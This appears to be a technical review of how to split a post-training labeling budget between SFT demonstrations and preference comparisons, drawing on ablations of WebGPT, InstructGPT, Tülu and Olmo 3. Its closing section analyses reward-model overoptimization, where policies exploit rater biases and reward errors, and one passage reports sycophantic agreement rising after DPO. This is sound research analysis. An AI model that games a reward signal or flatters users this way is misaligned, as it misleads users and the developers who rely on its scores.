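Five widely spaced splits can't pin down the best one, and the best one may shift with the task or the model. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for all the splits that are good enough. Let $P(N,s,B)$ be the score of a model of size $N$ trained with budget $B$ and SFT share $s$. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal region is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B) = \Big\{\, s \in [0,1] \;:\; P(N,s,B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{s'} P(N,s',B) \,\Big\}.$$

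If the best split gives a score of 60, a tolerance of 10% admits every split that scores at least 54.

They used the same four tasks and five shares, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples and models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. They based their main analysis on budgets of at least 5,000 because the ranking of splits was too unstable below that. The region's width is the distance between the lowest and highest qualifying shares. At a tolerance of 10%, the region covered 55 to 75% of the possible splits on most tasks for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The general pattern was similar when they replaced DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the scores of several answers the model gives to the same prompt.

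The split still matters, because a 10% loss is large. On the power-law curve for math described earlier, where accuracy grows as $D^{1/7.7}$, making up a 10% loss would take $(1/0.9)^{7.7} \approx 2.25$ times as many demonstrations. A developer who settles for a split at the edge of the region could therefore be wasting more than half of the money. At a tolerance of 2%, the same calculation gives 17% more demonstrations, which most people would accept to avoid a long search.

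A region can also be wide because training barely helps. Wang and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 7B already scored about 2.0 on their helpfulness measure before training and reached only about 2.3 afterward. Ten percent below 2.3 is 2.07, so the region includes splits that barely improve on the untrained model. Measuring the tolerance against the gain over the untrained model would be more useful for planning a budget. In this case, keeping 90% of the gain would require a score of 2.27.

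The near-optimal region generally widened as models grew, but the researchers warn against concluding that developers of large models can worry less about the split, because the tolerance was a percentage of each model's peak score. Suppose a bad split lowers the score by 4 points for both a small model that peaks at 20 and a large one that peaks at 70. A 10% tolerance allows the small model to lose 2 points and the large one 7, so the split counts as near-optimal only for the large model. When the researchers set the tolerance to a fixed number of points instead, the widening mostly persisted for Qwen but weakened for Llama. In math, only one of the five shares remained near-optimal for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

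They also tried cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10, this time measuring the SFT share in dollars. The region generally became wider as demonstrations became more expensive. The change in units may explain much of this. At a cost ratio of 10, dollar shares of 25%, 50% and 75% correspond to label shares of 3%, 9% and 23%. All three splits consist mostly of comparisons, so it isn't surprising that the resulting models are more alike.

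### Choosing a split

Wang and colleagues turn their results into a procedure for choosing a large model's share. The developer trains the smallest model in the family at the full budget with each of the five shares, notes which shares score within 5 or 10% of the best, and uses the midpoint of that range for the large model. Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on their runs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The chosen share was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at a tolerance of 5%, and in 97.1% at a tolerance of 10%.

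To compare those rates with an even split, they also checked how often a fixed SFT share of 50% was near-optimal in three settings.

| Setting | Small-model search, 5% tolerance | Fixed 50% share, 5% tolerance | Small-model search, 10% tolerance | Fixed 50% share, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, instructions | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

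The search clearly helps at the stricter tolerance. It also takes only about 100 minutes of GPU time, or about 2 dollars, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 10,000 examples per run.

The procedure requires the developer to have the labels first. One of the five runs uses only demonstrations and another uses only comparisons, both at the full budget, so the developer would have to spend twice the planned amount on labels. The procedure saves computing time, but that costs almost nothing here. It suits people who already have large sets of both kinds of labels, such as academics using public data.

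In an example with invented prices, a developer has $60,000 and pays $50 for each demonstration and $15 for each comparison.

| SFT share in dollars | Demonstrations | Comparisons | SFT share in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 3,600 | 3% |
| 25% | 300 | 3,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 600 | 2,000 | 23% |
| 75% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 100% | 1,200 | 0 | 100% |

If the developer spends 25% of the budget on demonstrations, it gets 300 demonstrations and 3,000 comparisons, so demonstrations make up only 9% of the labels. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend about three comparisons for each demonstration, which would make demonstrations 25% of the labels. At these prices, the developer would buy about 630 demonstrations and 1,890 comparisons, and would spend 53% of the budget on demonstrations. Someone who mistook the recommended 25% for a share of the budget would buy fewer than half as many demonstrations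 as recommended.

None of the splits in the table reaches 5,000 labels. At these prices, 60,000 dollars therefore falls in the range where Wang and colleagues found rankings too unstable for their main analysis, and where Raghavendra and colleagues give the least guidance. A small budget in these experiments can be a large sum for a developer who hires experts. SFT alone tends to win up to 1,000 demonstrations, and that many would cost 50,000 dollars.

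A full search over the five shares would require 1,200 demonstrations and 4,000 comparisons, which would cost 120,000 dollars. Dropping the two extreme shares, which are the least likely to be chosen, reduces the cost to 90,000 dollars, still 50% over budget. The developer could run the search with a fraction of the labels, but Wang and colleagues compared small and large models only at matched budgets, and the best split changes as the budget grows. A split chosen using 1,000 labels would probably include too many demonstrations for a budget of 10,000 labels.

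Buying in batches looks more practical, though these papers don't test it. The developer might spend the first 12,000 dollars on 120 demonstrations and 400 comparisons and train a small model on all of them. They would then train it twice more, leaving out 2,000 dollars' worth of data each time, first 40 demonstrations and then about 133 comparisons. If leaving out the demonstrations does more harm, the next batch should contain more demonstrations, following the equal-returns rule from the budget equation. The differences will be small and noisy. On a test with 500 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the developer would need a large test set and several runs with different random samples. They could afford the repeats because a run on a small model costs less than a dollar of computing time.

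Buying labels this way also lets the developer collect new comparisons from the current model, which the fixed datasets in both later papers didn't allow.

### Experts, judges and larger models

The demonstrations in the two later papers are poor substitutes for those a developer would buy from experts. The summarization task uses the same Reddit summaries that Wu and colleagues criticized. For helpfulness, Raghavendra and colleagues took the highest-rated answers from datasets with several rated answers per prompt. Producing such a demonstration requires judging as well as writing, so its price would depend little on an expert's writing time. For math, GPT-4o wrote the solutions.

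This could distort the results in either direction. Weak Reddit summaries make demonstrations look less useful than they could be. GPT-4o's solutions probably make them look better, because the model learns from a much stronger one at a fraction of a cent per answer. Raghavendra and colleagues found that human-written math solutions gave similar returns as the data grew, with a small difference in accuracy. Neither paper has data on expert work such as legal memos or medical advice.

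The two papers also use nearly all the same datasets. Wang and colleagues find the same broad trends, which confirms that the result holds for other model sizes and training settings but doesn't show that it would hold for other labels.

People judged the book summaries, but neither later paper used human judges to compare splits. The first used GPT-4o to decide win rates. Wang and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and helpfulness with a reward model based on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. ROUGE-L probably favors demonstrations, since a model trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries will share more words with them than one trained to write what raters prefer. A reward model may instead favor training on comparisons, particularly if it and the model it scores learned the same habits from raters. The math and instruction scores are more trustworthy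 because they don't depend on taste.

Neither later paper tests a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the models have 8 billion or fewer. Both papers use only LoRA, so it's uncertain whether the same splits would be best if developers trained all of a model's weights. Larger base models may need fewer demonstrations to learn a format, which would favor comparisons, but raters may find it harder to tell larger models' answers apart.

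Both papers also test each model on the kind of task it was trained for, and the best split could be different for a model that must handle unfamiliar requests. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers models trained on DNA, RNA and protein tasks, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on a task reward. In a DNA task, one model's accuracy on familiar biological pathways rose from 68% to 90% between 1 and 16 passes over the demonstrations. On unfamiliar pathways, its accuracy peaked at about 73% after 2 to 4 passes and fell back to 68% after 32. In a protein task, adding new demonstrations was safer than repeating old ones, though the gains flattened after about half of the data. For a fixed budget, Fesser and colleagues recommend a brief SFT stage and a larger share for reinforcement learning. Because their rewards came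 from the task itself, these results support keeping SFT short more than they support buying human comparisons.

The missing experiment would test several splits at each budget, with the same experts writing demonstrations and judging comparisons, and other people rating the results blind. It needn't be very expensive. With the book timings and a wage of 20 dollars an hour, 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons would cost about 29,000 dollars. Those labels would be enough to test all five splits at a budget of 10,000.

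## Which kind of data produced past gains

Few experiments hold the budget fixed, so developers often decide what to buy by looking at which kind of data seems to have improved earlier models. The usual evidence is an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one stage of training, keep the rest the same and measure the model again. They credit any change in the score to that stage.

*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) has an unusually complete comparison of training stages. The task is to translate a problem described in words into the mathematical form of dynamic programming, a method for planning a sequence of decisions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model using each stage alone and using both.

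| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| DPO only | 18.9% |
| SFT only | 34.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 40.2% |

SFT added 25.0 points by itself and 21.3 in a model that also had DPO. DPO added 9.8 points by itself but only 6.1 after SFT, presumably because the two stages partly teach the same things. Most developers publish scores only for the stages in the order they ran them, which credits SFT with anything that either stage could have taught. Here, demonstrations added much more by either measure. The training method matters too. When the researchers used GRPO instead of DPO after SFT, the model solved 58.3% of the problems.

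### A new stage is also new data

Even a complete ablation doesn't settle what to buy. Removing the comparisons from a finished model measures

$$Q(n_D, n_C) - Q(n_D, 0),$$

but a developer with a fixed budget needs to know

$$Q(n_D, n_C) - Q(n_D + n_C/c,\; 0),$$

because the price of $n_C$ comparisons would have paid for $n_C/c$ more demonstrations. If those demonstrations would have helped, the first difference is larger than the second, and the ablation makes comparisons look like a better purchase than they were.

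A training stage can also add unlabeled prompts and computing. InstructGPT, for example, had more than twice as many unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning as prompts with demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model. Some of the improvement after SFT may therefore come from more varied prompts and longer training, neither of which requires extra labels.

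### WebGPT

Among early systems, WebGPT's labeling budget is the easiest to work out because OpenAI published both the number of labels and the time they took. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that issues text commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then writes an answer from the passages it quoted. The base model couldn't do this because it hadn't learned the valid commands, so the team had to begin with demonstrations of people browsing.

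The *WebGPT* team collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, mostly on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About 16,000 of the comparisons trained the reward model, and the team kept the rest for evaluation. With the largest model, of 175 billion parameters, labelers gave these preferences:

| System | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and reinforcement learning | SFT alone | 58% |
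| SFT and best-of-64 | SFT alone | 68% |
| SFT and best-of-64 | The demonstrators' own answers | 56% |
| SFT and best-of-64 | The highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

The 68% reflects both the comparisons and the extra attempts at each question. A best-of-64 system browses and answers 64 times, so it visits many more websites than a model with one attempt. It needs the reward model to choose among the results, but the developer also pays for 64 attempts at every question. The 58% is a better estimate of how much the comparisons improved a model that answers once.

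The paper takes the win over the demonstrators as a sign that comparisons were essential, because imitation alone wouldn't be expected to win more than half the time. It acknowledges that a less noisy imitator might, as the chess models described earlier did. The system won 56% of the time against the demonstrators and 68% against the SFT model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates suggest that the SFT model would win only about 37% of the time against the demonstrators. So comparisons probably did make the model better than the demonstrators, but more demonstrations might also have helped.

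The team closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning just by tuning the SFT baseline's number of training passes and sampling temperature. Without this tuning, they would have credited the whole gap to comparisons. However, they tuned partly on the reward model's scores, so even the "SFT alone" model relied somewhat on comparisons.

*WebGPT* also reports that each doubling of the demonstrations raised the policy's reward-model score by about 0.13, and each doubling of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how good the answers are and the second measures how well the reward model predicts human choices. Comparing them would require knowing how much a more accurate reward model improves the answers, which can be very little. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison,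 Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a larger mixture of data and raised its score on RewardBench, a test of such models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the average score of the policy trained against it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6.

The figure for demonstrations gives a rough idea of what the money spent on comparisons could have bought instead. At 10 minutes each, the 16,000 comparisons took about 2,670 hours. At 15 minutes each, the same hours would have produced about 10,700 more demonstrations, for a total of 16,900. That is 1.44 doublings, worth about 0.19 reward points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of the time against the original SFT model. Reinforcement learning won 58% of the time. If the trend had continued, comparisons were only slightly better than more demonstrations would have been for a model that answers once, and the difference is small enough to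 be chance. Best-of-64 was much better than either.

### InstructGPT

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained on neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so these gains reflect the combined effect of both, although people often cite them as evidence for comparisons.

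Some of the gain attributed to labels may also be achievable with a prompt. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. In Bradley-Terry scores, those win rates correspond to leads of 1.73 and 0.90 points. If the scores are additive, a good prompt closed nearly half the gap between the models with almost no labeling.

When Ouyang and colleagues compared the stages, labelers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with the prompt, then the SFT model, and the model trained with reinforcement learning highest. The SFT baseline was strong. The team trained it for 16 passes and picked the best version by reward-model score, so it's less likely that comparisons won only because SFT was neglected. But the team didn't train an SFT model on the extra demonstrations that the ranking budget could have bought.

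In another test, the researchers replaced the demonstrations with about a million examples from FLAN or T0, two collections of public language tasks, and fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on them. Those models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers think this is partly because public datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while most user requests called for open-ended writing. In this case the kind of task in the training data mattered more than having about 80 times as many examples.

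### Which preferences and which algorithm

InstructGPT had one set of comparisons, so its results can't show whether another set would have done as well. Ivison and colleagues tested this by running DPO on a single SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, with each of 14 preference datasets. Tülu 2 is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on demonstrations. Its average score was 56.8 before DPO and ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 afterward, depending on the dataset.

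The choice of algorithm made much less difference. On five datasets, with the same labels for both methods, PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO. A developer therefore has more to gain from choosing good preference data than from replacing DPO with an algorithm that takes more compute.

All three datasets that lowered the average consisted of human choices. The two worst came from Chatbot Arena. Training on one cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and training on the other cut it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. A dataset's size was a poor predictor of its value. HelpSteer, with 9,270 samples, gave an average of 58.0, and HH-RLHF, with 158,530, gave 58.1. HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer on several qualities, so each sample probably costs more, but it would have to cost 17 times as much for the two datasets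 to cost the same.

The best results came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that models produced. The gains on it weren't evenly spread:

| Skill | Llama 2 base | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
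| Following instructions | – | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

Training on demonstrations came first and produced nearly all the gains in coding and safety. About 85% of the gains from the DPO stage, which used preference comparisons, were in truthfulness and instruction following. Neither stage added much factual knowledge, so a developer whose model already follows instructions well but lacks facts has little reason to expect much from either kind of label.

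Ivison and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B, which was trained from the same base model with both SFT and PPO. It scored 88.0 for truthfulness but only 24.7 for reasoning, lower than the base model. They give no score for this model before PPO, so comparing it with other finished models can't show whether SFT or PPO raised truthfulness or lowered reasoning.

### Better text or a better signal

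Tülu 3 8B, a later model from the same institute, improved even more after SFT. DPO raised its average on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.0. A final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved it further on two math tests and on IFEval, according to *Tulu 3* (2024).

However, many of the answers in the DPO stage came from much larger models, including versions of Llama and Qwen with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o picked the best ones. The 8-billion-parameter model may have improved simply because it was trained on better answers than it could write. If so, a developer could get the same benefit by using those answers as demonstrations.

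The control for this is to run SFT on the preferred answers alone. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs after removing all answers by models as strong as Llama. The model averaged 63.9 on eight tests before this training. SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average to 56.1 because the model was imitating weaker models. DPO on the full pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5, because the contrast between a weak answer and a weaker one was still useful for training.

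SFT trains a model to match examples, whereas DPO pushes it in the direction of the preferred answers without setting a stopping point. In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. After SFT on answers with 3 headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred 3 headings to 2, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. After DPO on the reversed pairs, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had 3 headings, the number barely changed.

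Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the DPO stage of Tülu 3 without strong models or judges. A small Qwen model generated every preferred answer, an even smaller one generated every rejected answer, and nobody checked which was better.

| Training | Average of 11 tests | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 32.8 |
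| DPO, Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO, Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 15.8 |

The pairs from small models worked as well as the originals. Having GPT-4o choose between the same answers gave a score of 62.9, so judging each pair individually added nothing over always preferring the bigger model's answer. On these results, neither text from a much stronger model nor a careful judge is necessary.

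Qwen 3B, whose answers were preferred, is strong in math, though. It averages 57.5, about the same as the Tülu SFT model, but its MATH score of 63.1 is twice Tülu's, so the improvement in math could still come from imitating a better model. Another result is harder to explain by imitation. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on grade-school math, just below Tülu's 76.0, yet DPO that preferred its answers to those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama raised Tülu to 81.5.

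In the cleanest test, the preferred answers were the model's own, so it had no better text to learn from. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The contrast between answers therefore does improve the model by itself, but only by 0.4 points, compared with about 6 when another family of models supplied the answers.

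Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers is possible in a simple classifier. Represent the correct rule and each model as vectors of length 1, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine between a model and the correct rule $\theta^*$. Training the student to prefer the better teacher $\theta_c$ to the worse one $\theta_r$ moves it along their difference, and

$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\; \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0.$$

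The difference always points partly toward the correct rule, even if the student is already better than both teachers. The teachers' mistakes also affect what the student learns, but with many dimensions they are mostly unrelated to the student's own mistakes. The useful part of the signal is proportional to $(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$, where $\alpha_0$ is the student's $\alpha$. The second factor is 0.75 for a student with 67% accuracy and 0.19 for one with 86%, so the same pairs would give the better student about a quarter as much useful signal. Language models are far more complicated, but this is another reason to expect comparisons to become less valuable as a model improves.

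*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), by contrast, finds that DPO's gains come mainly from the quality of the preferred answers and that the rejected answers matter comparatively little. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Geng and colleagues also got smaller gains when the preferred answers were much weaker than the model. They found that improving the preferred answers stopped helping only after those answers had reached the model's own level.

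### Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues used the same idea in Olmo 3, and their results include a control that matters for anyone with a large stock of demonstrations. After SFT on 2.27 million examples, further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. Pairing those same answers with much weaker ones from Qwen3 0.6B, and running DPO on 200,000 pairs, made it better. These are scores for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

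| Test | SFT | SFT and DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Average of all 17 scores | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

DPO raised 11 of the 17 scores and lowered the other 6. It added 2.2 points on average, and the final stage of reinforcement learning added 2.8. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), that stage used about 105,000 prompts, with rewards from automatic checks for some tasks and a model's judgments for others.

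The control shows that stronger text can't explain the gain from DPO, because training the model to imitate the same text made it worse. But that model had already been trained on millions of demonstrations. Geng and colleagues similarly caution that Tülu 3's earlier training on strong answers may have reduced the benefit of additional SFT. For a developer with only 500 demonstrations, each additional one could still help a lot. More preference pairs aren't always better. Ettinger and colleagues had to tune the size of the DPO dataset and stop training early to get good results.

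The size of a stage's dataset can also understate how much training the model has had. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* explains that the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3 starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint and then trains on another 2.2 million demonstrations. Comparing that version before and after DPO therefore shows the effect of DPO on a model that has already trained on about 4.5 million demonstrations.

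### Narrower tasks

Other matched comparisons of SFT and DPO give mixed results. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind another model's final answers, then used the reconstructions to teach a student. One version of the reconstruction model was trained with SFT on genuine reasoning, and another with DPO, using the same reasoning as the preferred response in each pair. Students taught by the DPO version scored between 2.4 and 16.7 points higher on five tests than those taught by the SFT version.

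The opposite happened in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which studies filling a gap in the middle of existing code. SFT on the preferred completions did about as well as ORPO, which learns from both sides of each pair, and DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper's explanation is that the model has to stop exactly where the gap ends. SFT teaches this directly by showing short, correct completions, whereas DPO can reward anything that differs from the rejected completion, including code that runs on too long. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also found that DPO did worse than SFT, but the researchers call the test exploratory and suspect that their choice of rejected answers affected the result.

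An improvement after DPO can be mistakenly credited to the preference pairs when more SFT could also produce it. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), on formal reasoning that an automatic solver can check, reports that DPO improved on SFT for every family of models. Most of the improvement was in reliability. The 4-billion-parameter models before and after DPO had 7,213 solved problems in common, counting any problem solved at least once, and DPO added only 25 and lost 8. In a smaller test on 180 problems, another model was given more SFT instead of DPO, and all its scores were slightly higher than the DPO model's.

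Larger models may gain more from preference comparisons. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning, SFT produced the larger improvement for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. At 27 billion, SFT left the share of correct answers unchanged, while DPO raised it by 8.7 points. But the test has only 110 questions, so DPO's 1.2-point improvement at 9 billion parameters amounts to about one question.

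### Length and shared tastes

The choice of judge can affect scores as much as the training does. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, and such judges tend to favor longer answers. In Tülu 3, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 20.6 points after DPO, almost a third of the total improvement over the 11 tests. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain falls from 5.8 to 4.3 points. The remaining gain can't be an effect of the judge, since most of the other tests have fixed answers or automatic checks. The AlpacaEval 2 scores for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are adjusted for length, which reduces the judge's bias but may not remove it.

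A judge may also share the tastes of whoever labeled the training pairs. When Ivison and colleagues trained against a reward model for longer, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores on IFEval and grade-school math fell. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would conclude that more preference training was still worthwhile.

Human judges can have the same problem. They preferred WebGPT's answers to its demonstrators' 56% of the time, but in the same comparison procedure that had produced its training labels. For the comparison with Reddit answers, the researchers hired new contractors, gave them only brief instructions and removed the citations, and WebGPT's answers were still preferred 69% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues brought in labelers who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data, and they ranked the models much as the original labelers had. Both results suggest that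 the models hadn't just learned one group's preferences, though new contractors may share many preferences with the old ones.

Ablations can also show which data caused harm. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* finds that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user's stated view, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Choosing the better answer in each pair by model size raised the rate more than having a GPT model judge the pairs. Individual judgments barely changed the average score in Geng and colleagues' experiment, but they may still be worth paying for if they prevent side effects that the average doesn't measure.

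### Attributions that survive

Demonstrations did the most to make base models usable. This was true for WebGPT's browser commands, for coding and safety in Tülu 2, and for the dynamic programming model, where it held regardless of the order of the stages. There is also good evidence from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 that preference pairs can improve a general model after further imitation has stopped working. Better text, response length and a judge biased in the model's favor don't explain all of the improvement.

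It's much less certain that human judgments produced the gains. In the recent open models with the best controls, models wrote the answers, and a model or a simple rule chose the better one. WebGPT and InstructGPT used human comparisons, but neither had a control that spent the same money on demonstrations. The book experiment had such a control, and comparisons did better, but only for summaries of single passages.

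The most useful control on the first batch of comparisons requires no new labels, because the preferred answers are already in the data. The developer trains one model with SFT on those answers and another with DPO on the pairs, starting from the same checkpoint and tuning both with equal care. If SFT does just as well, the rejected answers are contributing nothing, and the next dollar is probably better spent on good answers than on more comparisons.

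## How policies exploit comparisons

Even when comparisons improve a model more than demonstrations bought for the same money, the improvement may not last. Preference optimization raises an estimated score, and past some point the policy gets higher scores by exploiting errors in the estimate instead of giving better answers. Developers should include the cost of preventing or detecting this in the price of a comparison.

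### From a mild preference to a strong habit

Policies can exploit comparisons because raters overlook some faults and have tastes that have little to do with quality. The reward model learns those tastes and adds errors of its own. Training then pushes the policy toward answers with high scores, including some that score well because of these errors.

Suppose raters who see two equally correct answers choose the more confident one 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the confident answer about 0.4 points higher. Under the penalized objective described at the beginning, the best policy multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ this small gap multiplies the odds of the confident answer by almost 60. A policy that used to sound confident half the time will do so 98% of the time. It would match the raters' 60% only at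 $\beta = 1$.

SFT instead trains the policy to match a fixed set of demonstrations. If 60% of them sound confident, the loss is lowest when the model sounds confident 60% of the time, and longer training doesn't push it to 98%. The model can still copy the writers' faults, or copy their style without learning what they know, but SFT doesn't reward it for exaggerating either.

The reward model's own errors matter most for unusual answers. If raters preferred 200-word answers to 100-word ones, the reward model may give an even higher score to 1,000 words, although nobody ever compared answers of that length. Random errors would do less harm, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show with a simple model. Let the score be the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Answers with score $s$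 then have an average quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of every gain in score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, quality did fall. They think the main cause was answers unlike those the reward model had been trained on.

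### The rise and fall of true quality

Tracing this curve with human raters would be expensive, because researchers would need new judgments at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one.

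Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ measure how far the policy has drifted from where it started. Two formulas fitted the true score $R$, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}} \ln d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon the errors take over. For best-of-n, the drift depends only on the number of samples:

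$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$. A true score of 0 is the original policy's average.

| Answers sampled per prompt | $D_{\text{KL}}$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

The true score peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$. Beyond that, the selected answers get higher scores from the reward model but are worse, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about the same quality as picking the best of 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on new results for 60,000.

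For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, also invented values, the true score reaches 0.90 at a divergence of 20 and drops to 0.67 at a divergence of 64. In the experiments, reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-n for the same gain, and its true score peaked somewhat higher.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. This helps when the labeling budget is fixed, because a larger reward model needs more computing time but no extra labels. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started better, but its quality peaked at nearly the same amount of drift.

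### How the number of comparisons changes the curve

More comparisons raised the peak and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance, so optimizing against them improved the policy little. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times instead of once didn't. At the earlier estimate of 78 cents per grouped comparison, 2,000 would cost about $1,600. A developer who can't afford that many should be wary of training a reward model.

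Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat alignment as the problem of picking the best of many answers whose true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, using $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the divergence. They prove that the average gain $\Delta$ over the original policy satisfies

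$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain, so once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the bound and adds only risk.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. They raised the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n could reach with each reward model. A curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99% of the variation for the smallest model, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ did almost as well, so the exact form is still uncertain. The pattern held slightly less tightly when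 they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

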